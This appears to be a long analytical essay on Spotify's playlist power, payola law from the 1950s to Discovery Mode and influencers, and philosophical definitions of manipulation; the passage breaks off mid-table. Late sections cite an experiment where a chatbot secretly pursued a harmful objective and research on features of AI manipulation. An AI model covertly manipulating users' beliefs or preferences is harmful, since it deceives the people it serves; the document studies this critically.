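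The independents' gains may also reflect favouritism. To test for it, Aguiar and colleagues compared songs that had received the same amount of promotion. If the majors' songs went on to do better, curators had presumably promoted them less than their prospects warranted. The majors' songs did do better on Spotify's lists, and the gap was only about a third as large on the majors' own lists. Extra promotion itself produces plays, so the test probably understates any favouritism. On the other hand, radio promotion or something else outside the playlists may have helped the majors' songs, which would explain some of the gap without any bias on Spotify's part.

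Researchers at the University of East Anglia reached a very different verdict, arguing that artists on independent labels get less than their fair share of access to the most popular playlists (*Independent music squashed out of streaming playlists and revenue*, 2021). Part of the disagreement may be about what a fair share is. In the data of Aguiar and colleagues, independent labels supplied 79 per cent of the songs tested but never got more than about 55 per cent of the promotion, which looks unfair to independents. But a major-label song was over 14 times as likely as an independent one to reach the top 200, and only 2.6 times as likely to reach a Spotify list with half a million followers, which looks unfair to the majors. Neither measure is neutral, because counting songs gives equal weight to those hardly anyone wants, while using chart success rewards labels for advertising they have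 already bought.

Spotify's bargaining power is limited because a streaming service without a major label's catalogue would lose many of its users. But it can still shift some listening, and labels have to take that into account when they negotiate royalties. Aguiar and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pandora, an American internet radio service, found that it could play more or less of any major's music without a significant negative reaction from listeners. They also estimate that Spotify's new-music lists caused 16 per cent of plays among its top 200 songs in early 2020, up from 12 per cent in 2017.

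### What happened when Spotify moved the charts

Spotify can change what people play without changing the songs on any playlist. In *The Sound of Salience*, Rackowitz and Haampland (2025) studied a redesign of its app that made the Top 50 playlists less prominent. The charts had been at the top of the browse screen and became one category among many. They used play counts from 38 countries to compare songs just inside and just outside the Top 50, before and after the redesign.

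Entering the Global Top 50 raised a song's plays by 5.2 per cent before the change but by only 2.1 per cent afterwards, according to idw's *How platform design steers demand* (2025), a press release from the University of Hamburg. The effect of entering a national list fell by 57 per cent in the United States, 64 per cent in Germany and 66 per cent in Britain. Plays also shifted from the biggest hits to a wider range of songs.

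Many people had probably played the Top 50 because it was the easiest thing to play, since moving a button is unlikely to have halved their fondness for hits. But the redesign coincided with a larger supply of personalised playlists, so some listeners may have left the charts for something they liked better, and the study can't separate the two causes. On either explanation, plays from a prominent list are weak evidence that people like what is on it.

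### Plays or taste

If playlists gave people a lasting liking for songs, some of the extra plays should continue after a song leaves the list. On all four of the big editorial lists that Aguiar and Waldfogel studied, songs lost fewer plays on leaving than they had gained on joining. On RapCaviar, a hip-hop list, the loss was less than half the gain. New fans may not explain the difference, because songs that fall out of the top 200 when they leave a list also disappear from the data, so the worst losses aren't counted. In the later and much larger study by Aguiar and colleagues, the gain and the loss were nearly identical, at 6.63 and 6.61 daily plays per thousand followers.

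That match doesn't rule out lasting effects either. If some followers save a song to their own collections during its ten weeks on a list, their plays build up gradually and continue after the song leaves, so neither jump includes them. Aguiar and Waldfogel acknowledge that their estimates leave out this kind of listening.

New Music Friday offers better evidence of persistence. Songs stay on it for only seven days, yet a high rank made a song more likely to be in the top 200 a hundred days later, and there was no sharp drop when the week ended. This shows that a song's success lasted, but not that any listener's liking for it did. Early plays can put a song on the charts or on other playlists, where new listeners find it, so the audience on day 100 may include few of the people who heard it in the first week.

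In April and May 2019, Spotify showed a shelf of ten recommended podcasts to 852,937 subscribers who had never played one in the app. Half the groups of users, chosen at random, got recommendations based on their music listening, while the others got whatever was popular with people of their age, gender and country. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) report that personalised recommendations led to 28.9 per cent more podcast plays over two weeks. Plays that began elsewhere in the app, such as through search, rose by 10.5 per cent, and Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations might therefore affect preferences.

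Their own follow-up is evidence against that. The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf a few weeks later, which would have narrowed the later differences anyway, and two weeks is a short time to acquire a taste. Still, the result suggests that most of the extra listening depended on having the shelf.

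Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, asked people about their attitudes as well as tracking their behaviour. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew little electronic music, and sent them a three-minute mix of it every weekday for four weeks. Half received mixes from a wide range of styles and half received only trance. Participants rated their openness to the genre from 0 to 5 before, during and a month after the four weeks. Openness had risen slightly by the end, but a month later the difference from the starting level was no longer statistically significant. The variety of the mixes had no detectable effect on openness, but people who received the varied mixes explored the music afterwards more often, even after sessions they had disliked.

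In a survey at the end of the study, participants reported a clearer change. They rated their appreciation of electronic music at 3.67 out of 5 and recalled it as 3.07 before the study. They may have noticed something the openness scale missed, or they may have misremembered their earlier attitude or told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Every participant received electronic music, so the study had no comparison group to show how attitudes would have changed without it. Four weeks of short mixes is also far less exposure than the year of Fridays in the folk listener example.

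### Variety

Streaming seems to broaden what people hear. Aguiar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hannes Datta and others, which found that people listen to more music, and a wider variety of it, when they stream it than when they own it. A subscriber can try an unfamiliar album without risking the price of a record.

Whether recommendations add to that variety is less clear. Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of a person's podcasts by their entropy,

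$$H=-\sum_{c} s_c \ln s_c$$

where *s* is the share of her listening in category *c*. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides her time equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. Among people who played any podcasts, the average was 11.5 per cent lower with personalised recommendations, while differences between people grew by about 6 per cent. Each person's listening became narrower and less like everyone else's. Holtz and colleagues also cite an observational study of Spotify by Anderson and others, who found that people's listening was more varied when they chose for themselves than when algorithms chose, and that those whose listening became more varied over time did so by relying less on the algorithms. That study can't show which came first, a wish for variety or a move away from recommendations.

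Other researchers have found the reverse pattern. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes work by Hosanagar and others in which personalised recommendations made people buy more and made their purchases more alike. This can happen if four people each play a different song and a recommender then sends them all to the same two. Each person now hears two songs instead of one, but the group as a whole hears two instead of four.

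A company and a critic could also truthfully report opposite effects of recommendations on variety by choosing different comparisons. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes simulations based on music streaming and online shopping data, in which users accept recommendations at a set rate and the software learns from what they then consume. At the end of a run, users who had accepted more recommendations could appear to have more varied consumption than those who had accepted fewer. But when the researchers held the rate fixed and followed the same users over time, each user's variety fell with every recommender system they tried. Variety across all users often fell too as the influence of recommendations grew.

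Recommendations may also change which songs get made. In modelling the music business, Schnidman (2026) assumes that producers design songs to suit Spotify's recommender system. To the extent that they do, even a listener who ignores playlists chooses from a catalogue the system has helped shape.

### Power and its abuse

One argument for curation is the size of the catalogue, which on Spotify grows by over 100,000 songs a day, according to idw. Spotify's editors seem reasonably good at searching it. About 17 per cent of the songs on the New Music Friday lists reached the top 200 in at least one country, compared with under 2 per cent of all new songs, although the lists caused part of that success. A high rank helped artists with no earlier releases about as much as established ones, so the lists introduce people to music they had no other reason to look for.

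The worry is that a single company makes so many of these choices. Thousands of American radio stations and record shops used to make them, and one programmer's whims or debts affected one town. Spotify's new-music playlists reach listeners worldwide, and the company also controls how easily users find its competitors' playlists. Aguiar and colleagues cite evidence that in 2019 Spotify rearranged its app in a way that made its own playlists more visible and the major labels' playlists less visible.

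Having power over what people hear is different from abusing it. A curator has power if its choices change what people play, and the playlist studies establish that Spotify has considerable power. A curator abuses its power if it uses it against the people who rely on it or misleads them about how it chooses songs. Aguiar and Waldfogel limited themselves to measuring power, and noted that the effect on listeners' welfare depends on whether the promoted songs satisfy them more or less than the songs they would otherwise have played.

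Favouring cheaper music is a good test of the distinction. Aguiar told UZH News, the University of Zurich's news site, that Spotify had brought a kind of democratisation of access to music, largely out of self-interest. A selfish motive isn't necessarily harmful. If listeners enjoy the independent songs as much as the ones they displaced, the major labels lose income but listeners lose nothing they would notice. It would be different if Spotify knowingly gave listeners songs they liked less, or let them believe its editors had ignored cost when they had not, but play counts can't establish whether it did either.

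## How regulators treated payment for airplay and placement

US federal law has never banned paying a radio station to play a record, but the station must tell its listeners about the payment. Congress settled on that rule in 1960, after a scandal in which the loudest calls for a crackdown came from the largest music companies.

Music publishers were paying for performances before radio existed. From the late nineteenth century, they hired "pluggers" to persuade bands to perform their songs, and rewarded bandleaders with cash, gifts or a share of the royalties. *Pay-to-Playlist* (Buccafusco and García, 2022), a legal study of payola from sheet music to streaming, describes the leading publishers' repeated attempts to stop the practice. In 1917 they formed an association that could fine a publisher $5,000 for paying a performer, but the payments continued.

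By the 1950s, record companies were paying disc jockeys personally for airplay. Section 317 of the Communications Act of 1934 already required stations to announce any payments they received, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, had no authority over disc jockeys. A disc jockey at a small station might collect $25 to $50 a week, and some in the big cities collected several times their salaries in these payments.

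By 1959 the New York District Attorney, the FCC, the House of Representatives and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, had opened investigations into payola, or payment for airplay. Two famous disc jockeys, Dick Clark and Alan Freed, attracted most of the attention. Clark's companies owned the copyrights to 160 songs, and his programmes played those songs much more often after he acquired them. The chairman of the House subcommittee called him "a fine young man", and his career recovered. Freed, who played records by Black artists when many stations refused to, would not sign a statement that he had never taken payola. He pleaded guilty to commercial bribery in New York and later died broke.

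Buccafusco and García think the payola scandal had less to do with protecting listeners than with competition and race. ASCAP, the older of two organisations that collected royalties for songwriters, had once licensed 97 of the songs in a typical Top 100, and its rival BMI had licensed three. By the mid-1950s the proportions had reversed, because BMI represented the writers of rock and roll and rhythm and blues. ASCAP blamed payola for the change, and one songwriter told a congressional committee that most rock and roll songs were junk. This history makes the hearings poor evidence that listeners had suffered, but it doesn't show that secret payments were harmless, since self-interested complaints can still be correct.

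### Who must tell whom

The 1960 amendments to the Communications Act closed the gap by requiring disclosure in two steps. Suppose a label gives a disc jockey $500 to play a single. Section 507 (numbered 508 in the US Code) requires both the label and the disc jockey to tell the station before the record airs. Section 317 then requires the station to announce that someone paid for the airplay, and who. Anyone who fails to tell the station can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

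A station must use "reasonable diligence" to find out from its staff and the people it deals with whether payments were made. The FCC expects more diligence from a station that reports its plays to the music charts than from an all-news station. Having employees sign a promise to obey the law may not be enough.

The announcement can be short. Oxenford (2026), in *FCC Consent Decree With iHeart Discusses how Exchanging Airplay for Discounts*, a broadcasting lawyer's guide to the rules, suggests that it would probably do to name the band as the song's sponsor just before playing it. The harder matter is what counts as payment, since the law covers any "money, service or other valuable consideration". On Oxenford's reading and the FCC's own rulings, the main cases come out like this:

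| Arrangement | Must the station announce a sponsor? |
|---|---|
| A label pays a disc jockey to play a record | Yes |
| A band waives its fee for a station's concert in return for more airplay | Yes |
| A band plays the concert, and the station plays its songs more to promote the event, with no deal about airplay | No |
| A restaurant gives free meals in return for friendly mentions that don't sound like advertising | Yes |
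| A shop supplies free goods in return for an ordinary advertisement | No, because the advertisement already identifies the sponsor |
| A promoter and a disc jockey exchange gifts as friends | No, under a 1979 FCC ruling |

ASCAP objected in 1960 that a rule allowing announced payments would amount to approving payola. Congress passed the rule anyway. The FCC justifies the rule on the grounds that listeners have a right to know when someone is trying to persuade them, and who it is.

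According to Buccafusco and García, knowing which songs someone paid for is supposed to help listeners in two ways: they can be sceptical of those songs and less wary of the rest. If a disc jockey plays ten records and announces that a label paid for two, a listener can still treat the other eight as his honest choices, but if she knows only that labels sometimes pay him, she has reason to doubt all ten.

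Having to announce a payment also discourages it. The music professionals whom Buccafusco and García interviewed regarded paying for promotion as unseemly and bad for the reputation of both sides. A disclosure rule that formally permits payola may therefore prevent a good deal of it, but nobody has a reliable count of secret payments, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Promoters, settlements and fines

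Record companies soon found ways around the rule. After the FCC ruled in 1979 that social exchanges between friends were not payola, labels paid independent promoters, who then lavished gifts on their "friends" at radio stations. Each promoter claimed exclusive access to certain stations, and a small group came to control much of the business. Some stations also sold "paper adds", falsely reporting that they had played a song so that it would rise in the charts and other stations would pick it up. Paper adds made songs look more popular than they were, much as the false download counts did in the Music Lab experiments.

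In 2004 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, began investigating the four major record companies. Sony BMG settled for $10 million and Warner for $5 million in 2005, and Universal settled for $12 million and EMI for $3.75 million in 2006. Sony BMG also agreed to stop trading money and expensive gifts for airplay, to disclose anything of value it gave to stations, and to hire a compliance officer.

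The FCC then investigated the broadcasters, and in 2007 Clear Channel, CBS Radio, Entercom and Citadel paid a combined $12.5 million to end the investigations. They also had to limit the gifts their stations took from labels, record what they received, and train their staff. In a separate agreement with independent labels, the four companies promised 8,400 half-hours of airtime for local and independent music. This went beyond disclosure by giving some airtime to musicians whom the payments had arguably shut out.

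### A free concert as payment

The FCC's next large case concerned Clear Channel, which had by then renamed itself iHeartMedia. In January 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee told the FCC that stations were giving more airtime to artists who performed at their events for free, and hinting that artists who refused might lose airplay. The FCC's press release (2026) uses the industry's nickname for the practice, "showola". An artist who gives up a fee in exchange for airplay is still paying for it.

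iHeartMedia denied that it made such deals. It told the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, that artists valued its festivals as promotion, in the way that a film studio values a trailer. According to the company, nobody promised performers extra plays or threatened those who declined.

The FCC's *In the Matter of iHeartMedia, Inc* (2026) ended the investigation in July 2026 without establishing who was right. It is a consent decree, a settlement with the force of an order. iHeartMedia admitted no liability and paid no fine, but it accepted duties that last for three years in return for the FCC dropping the case.

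Some of these are ordinary compliance measures, including a senior officer to oversee the rules, yearly training, a hotline and whistleblower protection. iHeartMedia must also tell every artist it invites that performing will not affect airplay, and give performers an address for reporting suspected payola to the FCC. For its biggest events, and for all its concerts in ten cities, it must list the performers on a public website, and its music stations must mention the list on air from time to time.

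The list must include a statement that performers may see a "natural increase" in airplay around the event. This is hard to reconcile with telling the same artists that performing won't affect their airplay. Oxenford explains that stations naturally play a band more when they are promoting its concert, and that only a deal triggers the duty to announce a sponsor. But if artists notice for themselves that those who perform get played, no deal is necessary, and the decree, which covers an "agreement or understanding", may not apply.

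iHeartMedia must also send the FCC figures that could expose a pattern. For each of the three years, it has to list the artists it invited to the events on its website, whether they accepted, what it paid them, and how much airplay they received in the three months before and after the performance. The trouble is that an artist who declined has no performance to count from, so the decree leaves it unclear whether the airplay figures must cover such artists. They are the ones who would have suffered if the alleged threats were real.

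Officials have also given different accounts of whom the rule is meant to protect. The decree's stated aims are to let consumers know who is trying to persuade them and to protect honest broadcasters and sponsors from unfair competition. Carr's statement was mostly about getting artists "a fair shake". An on-air announcement helps listeners but does little for a young band that had to play for free.

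### Coase's defence of payola

In his 1979 article *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting*, the economist Ronald Coase argued that payola was a reasonable way to allocate airtime. Coase reasoned that a station can play far fewer records in a day than labels would like, and that each play is valuable because it helps to sell the record. The later playlist studies found the same kind of value on Spotify, where a place on Today's Top Hits brought a song millions of extra plays.

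Coase's next premise is that people will compete for a valuable thing even when it has no price. If labels can't pay for airtime, they will hire more promoters, give parties and court programme directors, which uses up time and money without producing better music. A payment costs the label just as much, but the station receives the money and can spend it on its programmes. This is the strongest part of the case, and the history of the independent promoters supports it.

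His argument also depends on a link between what a label bids and what listeners like. A label will pay most for a record that it expects to sell well once people have heard it, so on this view the highest bid tends to be for a record that many people will like. But the link is loose, because a label's bid also depends on its profit per copy. Suppose airplay would sell 1,000 extra copies of one record at a profit of $5 each, and 2,000 extra copies of another at a profit of $2 each. The first label can bid up to $5,000 and the second only $4,000, so the station plays the first record even though airplay would sell twice as many extra copies of the second.

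The exposure experiments suggest that repetition can make people like a song, at least for a while. If so, a label that pays for airplay is partly paying to create the preference that is supposed to justify the airtime, and later sales can't show that listeners got what they would otherwise have wanted.

Coase relied on competition to protect listeners. If a station takes money to play records that its audience dislikes, people will switch to another station. Buccafusco and García accept this, but note that a disc jockey may keep the bribe while his employer loses listeners. They think the argument is even stronger online, where changing playlists takes a second. But competition works best against records that people dislike. A listener who finds the paid songs tolerable has no reason to switch, and no way of knowing that she would have preferred the songs they displaced.

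The last argument in defence of payola is that banning it protects the companies already at the top. Small labels in the 1950s often preferred payola because major labels had influence with station owners, while a small label could at least afford to pay a local disc jockey. Critics can reply that payola shuts out artists with no money and that the major labels can outbid everyone else.

Buccafusco and García answer by comparing small payments to playlist owners and influencers with lottery tickets for places at a selective school. The school in their analogy has always chosen pupils by a secret formula favouring the well connected, and now gives a tenth of its places by lottery. Rich parents can buy more tickets, but they can't buy them all, so some poorer children get in who previously had no chance. Buccafusco and García admit they can't test the model, because the payments are secret.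 It also depends on small payments having a real chance of winning listeners. If the major labels' spending drives up the price of every useful placement, small labels could pay more than before and end up with no more listeners.

Even if Coase's argument is correct, it supports only the sale of airtime, which the law already allows, so defending secret sales would take a further argument. If a label will pay less once the station has to name it, then part of what it was buying was listeners' mistaken belief that the disc jockey had chosen the record on merit.

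Buccafusco and García try to supply the missing step by comparing two paid promotions in one video. An influencer with 103 million followers recommends a $75 nail polish kit while dancing to a new song, and discloses neither payment. If one follower in 10,000 buys the kit because of the deception, about 10,000 people will have spent a total of about $750,000 on something that may be useless. Followers hear the song for free, and by the end of the video they have heard enough to judge it. Buccafusco and García add that they know of nobody who claims to have been tricked into liking a song.

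It would be surprising if listeners complained about paid airplay. In the exposure experiment with sequences of piano notes, people came to prefer the ones they had heard most often while barely remembering which those were. Someone whose liking arose that way would have no reason to complain. Promotion can also waste listeners' time. Participants in Music Lab downloaded fewer songs when false popularity counts sent them to weaker ones. Buccafusco and García are right that one bad song does trivial harm, but their comparison is much less relevant to a year of paid songs from a source the listener trusts. They also mention the legal scholar Ellen Goodman's broader concern that hidden promotion may erode people's trust in tastemakers generally.

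### Where the broadcast rule stops

Section 317 applies to radio broadcasts, and FCC rules extend similar duties to television and cable. Neither applies to streaming services or social media. A label that secretly pays a radio presenter to play a song breaks federal payola law, but it can pay the owner of a popular Spotify playlist to add the same song without breaking that law. Spotify's terms forbid selling places on playlists, so the owner may be in breach of contract.

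Discovery Mode, the programme through which Spotify has favoured labels' priority songs since 2020, has no close equivalent in the radio scandals. The label hands over no money, but accepts a lower royalty on plays of those songs in the parts of the app where Spotify promotes them. If the royalty falls by a fraction *c*, the label breaks even on those plays when

$$\frac{\text{plays with promotion}}{\text{plays without it}}=\frac{1}{1-c}$$

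If the royalty were cut by 30 per cent, for example, plays would have to rise by 43 per cent to make up for it. A label might accept a smaller rise if it expected new fans to go on playing the song elsewhere at the full rate. But songs compete for recommendations, so if every label joined, no song would gain an advantage and all would earn the lower royalty. Two members of Congress, Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson, warned Spotify of such a "race to the bottom" in 2021.

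Section 507's reporting requirement would also serve no purpose with Discovery Mode. A bribed disc jockey deceives his employer as well as his audience, so the law makes him report the payment to the station. Spotify itself sells the promotion in Discovery Mode, so only listeners could be unaware of it. Buccafusco and García, who are relaxed about most paid promotion online, worry more about this kind. Spotify doesn't state how much extra promotion a song will get, and could reduce it without the musicians finding out.

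In November 2025 a subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued Spotify in federal court in New York, calling Discovery Mode a modern form of payola (*Capolongo v. Spotify USA Inc*, 2025). She said that she liked little-known independent artists but that Spotify kept recommending Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber in playlists it had advertised as made just for her. Since federal payola law didn't apply, she sued for fraud and under New York's laws on false advertising and deceptive practices. Spitzer had also relied on the deceptive practices law. Capolongo argued that she had paid for neutral recommendations, and asked the court to make Spotify disclose when commercial incentives affected its recommendations.

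Spotify discloses in a menu within its personalised playlists that "commercial considerations may influence" recommendations, and explains that labels can prioritise songs. Capolongo objected that few people would find the notice and that it doesn't identify the songs. The second objection is stronger, because a general notice leaves a listener to doubt every song or none, as she would if she knew only that her disc jockey sometimes takes money.

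Spotify called the allegations "nonsense", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices*. The company said Discovery Mode affects only Radio, Autoplay and certain Mixes, not Discover Weekly or the AI DJ, two of the features Capolongo had named. It also said that many independent musicians use the programme and have praised it.

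If that is correct, it weakens her account of her own experience. Her complaint itself quotes the part of Spotify's notice that names the affected features. Hearing a lot of Drake is weak evidence of payment in any case, because software that favours popular songs would recommend him without payment. However, the reply as reported doesn't address her objection that listeners can't tell which songs Discovery Mode has promoted in the features where it operates.

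No court has decided whether that is deceptive. On 30 April 2026 Judge John Koeltl sent the dispute to private arbitration, as Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit* reports. Spotify's terms of use require arbitration, and Capolongo had kept using the service after Spotify notified her of the latest version by email and pop-up. The judge dismissed the claims she had brought on behalf of other users and paused the rest of the case. She had estimated her own loss at $5 to $21. Few people would pursue a company on their own over that amount, so arbitration terms like Spotify's make listeners unlikely to get a ruling on the question.

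In a dispute between musicians, the rapper Drake alleged that Universal had promoted a song by accepting lower Spotify royalties in exchange for recommendations and by paying influencers, among other methods. *Payola Controlla*, an article in the New York University law journal JIPEL, reports that he settled a payola claim with iHeartMedia and that the remaining claims against Universal were dismissed.

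### Influencers and paid ranking

Much of the trade in undisclosed promotion has moved to social media. In NPR's *Music influencers are getting paid to promote songs* (2026), five people who recommend music online said they took money from labels or marketing agencies without telling their followers. One with over 80,000 TikTok followers charges $150 to $400 a video, and another with 1.1 million charges roughly $300 to $600. Typically, the label or agency asks for a price, then approves the influencer's draft before it goes up. The Fader's *How music promo learned to blend into your feed* (2026) describes the aim as making the song fit in with the account's usual posts.

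All five told NPR that they accept money only for songs they would probably have recommended anyway. That may be true of each song but still misleading, because someone who likes fifty songs and has time to post ten will tend to choose the ones she is paid for. The influencer with 1.1 million followers said that labels often ask creators not to disclose the payment because videos with a disclosure do worse. If he is right, the payment matters to the audience, whatever Buccafusco and García may think of the harm.

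The FTC tells influencers to disclose clearly any financial relationship with a brand they post about. In a video, the disclosure should be in the picture and sound as well as the caption. The FTC's Endorsement Guides require disclosure of a "material connection", such as a payment, that people wouldn't expect and that might affect how much weight they give a recommendation. Whether this covers songs is disputed. Tubefilter (2024), a news site about online video, reported that the rules apparently don't apply to song promotion, and Buccafusco and García write that they don't. But the regulations they cite are the FCC's rules for cable and broadcasting, which don't determine what the FTC's rules cover, and they acknowledge elsewhere that FTC rules may apply to paid promotion online. Nothing in the guidance that NPR quotes exempts music. When NPR asked the FTC, the agency replied that it decides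 case by case.

One influencer told NPR that music seemed different because "no one's really buying anything". The Guides are also weak here because they depend on what the audience expects. Buccafusco and García suggest that young people already assume influencers take money. If hidden payments became so common that everyone expected them, the case for requiring disclosure would weaken, even though listeners still would not know which recommendations to discount.

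European Union law deals with paid ranking more directly. Under a 2019 directive, in force across member states since May 2022, it is always an unfair practice for a company to show consumers search results without clearly disclosing any advertisement or any payment made specifically to rank higher. The preamble counts indirect payments too, such as a higher commission on each sale. Accepting a lower royalty to get more recommendations looks very similar to paying that higher commission.

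However, the ban covers only results that answer a consumer's search. A typed request to an assistant for new electronic music might well count as a search, but a song that plays automatically after an album ends probably would not. More generally, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors behind their recommendations. This is closer to Spotify's general notice than to an announcement before each paid song.

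### What an announcement leaves open

Disclosure law protects a listener's ability to judge why someone is recommending a song. It doesn't limit how much airplay a station may sell, and a song may still be poor even if the station discloses the payment. It also offers little to artists who can't afford to pay. Experiments are needed to determine whether labeling a recommendation changes what people choose, especially in a chat with an AI system.

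If the broadcast rule applied to the assistant of the listener who moved from folk to electronic music, the disclosed-payment case would be lawful and the hidden-payment case would not. The listening-time case would raise no issue, because nobody paid to have the songs played. Yet the company made money from keeping her listening, and she knew no more about why the songs had changed than if a label had bribed the company. The rule would also not cover a service that favoured songs with low royalties on its own initiative. The service would save money much as it does with Discovery Mode, but without a deal there would be no payment to disclose.

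The rule also treats each play separately, even though tastes form over many plays. A listener who learns in March that a label paid for a song can discount the recommendation. By December she may have forgotten the notice and come to like the song and others in the same style. Whether she then has any complaint depends on what makes an influence manipulative, which regulators never had to define under payola law.

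## Definitions of manipulation, tested on cases

Payola law concerns whether somebody paid and whether the audience was told. Philosophers who study manipulation ask more broadly what makes some ways of influencing a person wrong, and they disagree about the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) sorts most of the proposals into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure too mild to count as coercion. Pressure matters least for music, though a chat assistant could apply it by nagging.

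Six cases bring out the differences:

- Labelled advertisement: between two songs, a streaming service plays a spot for a new album, and the screen identifies it as an advertisement.
- Unlabelled paid song: a label secretly pays a curator to recommend a song. The listener loves it, and would have loved it however she had come across it.
- False counts: a service inflates a song's play count so that more people will try it, much as the Music Lab researchers did with downloads.
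- Plain repetition: a radio programmer plays a song every day because he knows that people come to like what they hear often. Nobody has paid him.
- Jazz friend: a friend announces that he is going to turn the listener into a jazz lover, and spends a winter playing her records and explaining them.
- Narrowing recommender: software trained to keep people listening gives her a smaller and smaller range of music, and her taste narrows with it. Nobody intended this.

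### What each definition requires

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by asking themselves what was affecting their choice. The vulnerabilities include biases that most people share, such as following the crowd, and personal ones, such as feeling low on a particular evening. They reason that people can allow for an influence they can see, but a hidden one leaves them acting for reasons they don't recognise. They consider this a harm even if the influence makes the person healthier or richer, though they accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving someone's life, can justify it.

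The usual objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that some manipulation happens in plain view. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects examples from other philosophers and adds new ones. In one, a man who wants a promotion keeps offering drinks to his rival, a recovering alcoholic, and makes no secret of why. In another, an expert in online marketing notices advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

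Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Under the definition, if a buyer sees through a car salesman's appeal to his pride, the salesman has not manipulated him. Susser and colleagues would say that the salesman tried to manipulate him and failed. That seems fair, since "deceive" works the same way, and a liar whom nobody believes has deceived no one. But this reply doesn't help with the drinks, which work even though the victim knows what her rival is doing.

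In an experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some of them saw notices during the conversation that named the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives and explained how they worked. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no notices. Concealment therefore seems to have accounted for most, but not all, of the chatbot's influence. The notices were far more detailed than the word "sponsored", so the result may not hold for ordinary labels.

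The idea that manipulation bypasses reason has a strict version and a loose one. On the strict version, the person's deliberation plays no part in the influence, as people imagine happens with subliminal advertising. This excludes flattery and guilt trips, because their targets are still thinking. On the loose version, any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, even dressing smartly for an interview. That version fits musical taste especially badly, since hardly anyone comes to like a tune by reasoning.

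A better version is that manipulation subverts reason. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Massimo Renzo more recently defended a similar view, that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, and does this by exploiting her ability to reason. Raz's wording suits the six cases better because it covers preferences and doesn't mention intention. But it leaves open what counts as perverting a process that was never very rational.

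Noggle's own definition, from 1996, belongs to the trickery group. He defined manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions" to fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief ought to be true, an emotion ought to suit the situation, and attention ought to go to whatever matters most for the choice. Whether an act is manipulative depends on the manipulator's own view of these norms. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father who talks his daughter out of a trip to New York by telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Barnhill calls this manipulation, but it isn't on Noggle's 1996 definition, because the father sincerely thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty.

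This definition is hard to apply to taste because nobody can say what the norm for a taste would be. If loving electronic music is no worse than loving folk, then getting someone to love electronic music can't make her desires fall short of a norm. A charge of manipulation has to rest on what she believed or felt while her taste was changing, or on where somebody directed her attention.

Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. On his account, someone manipulates a person if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. He first called this attitude carelessness, but later, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, changed the term to indifference because "carelessness" suggested laziness, and manipulators often plan with great care. The test is whether the influencer would have used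 the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Many sellers and most parents of small children would fail it. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't use "manipulation" to condemn, but anyone who does must also explain when indifference wrongs people.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that a statement or action can be manipulative if it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This definition depends heavily on the word "sufficiently", because a mortgage calls for more reflection than a three-minute song. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he defines manipulation more narrowly, as "a form of trickery" that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He illustrated it by telling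 his interviewer that he had worked on his book for 15 years, had two children and two dogs, and didn't know how he would cope if people disliked it. This is an odd example of trickery, because anyone can see what he is doing, and it fits his earlier definition better.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't commit themselves to a single definition. They describe four features on which a definition for AI systems could draw:

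- Incentive: changing the person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would increase the reward the system receives in training.
- Intent: people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: the influence leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

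They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. If someone knows about an influence and agrees to it, they call it persuasion, and if she knows but doesn't agree, they call it coercion. Coercion is a strange description of the baby advertisements, because the marketing expert was free to ignore them.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies each author's wording to the six cases, though none of the authors discusses these cases in exactly this form. For Sunstein, it uses the 2016 version of his definition.

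| Case | Hidden influence | Subverted reason | Broken norms | Indifference | Too little appeal to reflection | Which of the four features are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled advertisement | No | Only if it works by mood | No, if honest | Usually | Only if it works by mood | Incentive, intent |
| Unlabelled paid song | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, through a false belief | Yes | Probably | Incentive, intent, covertness |
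| False counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All four |
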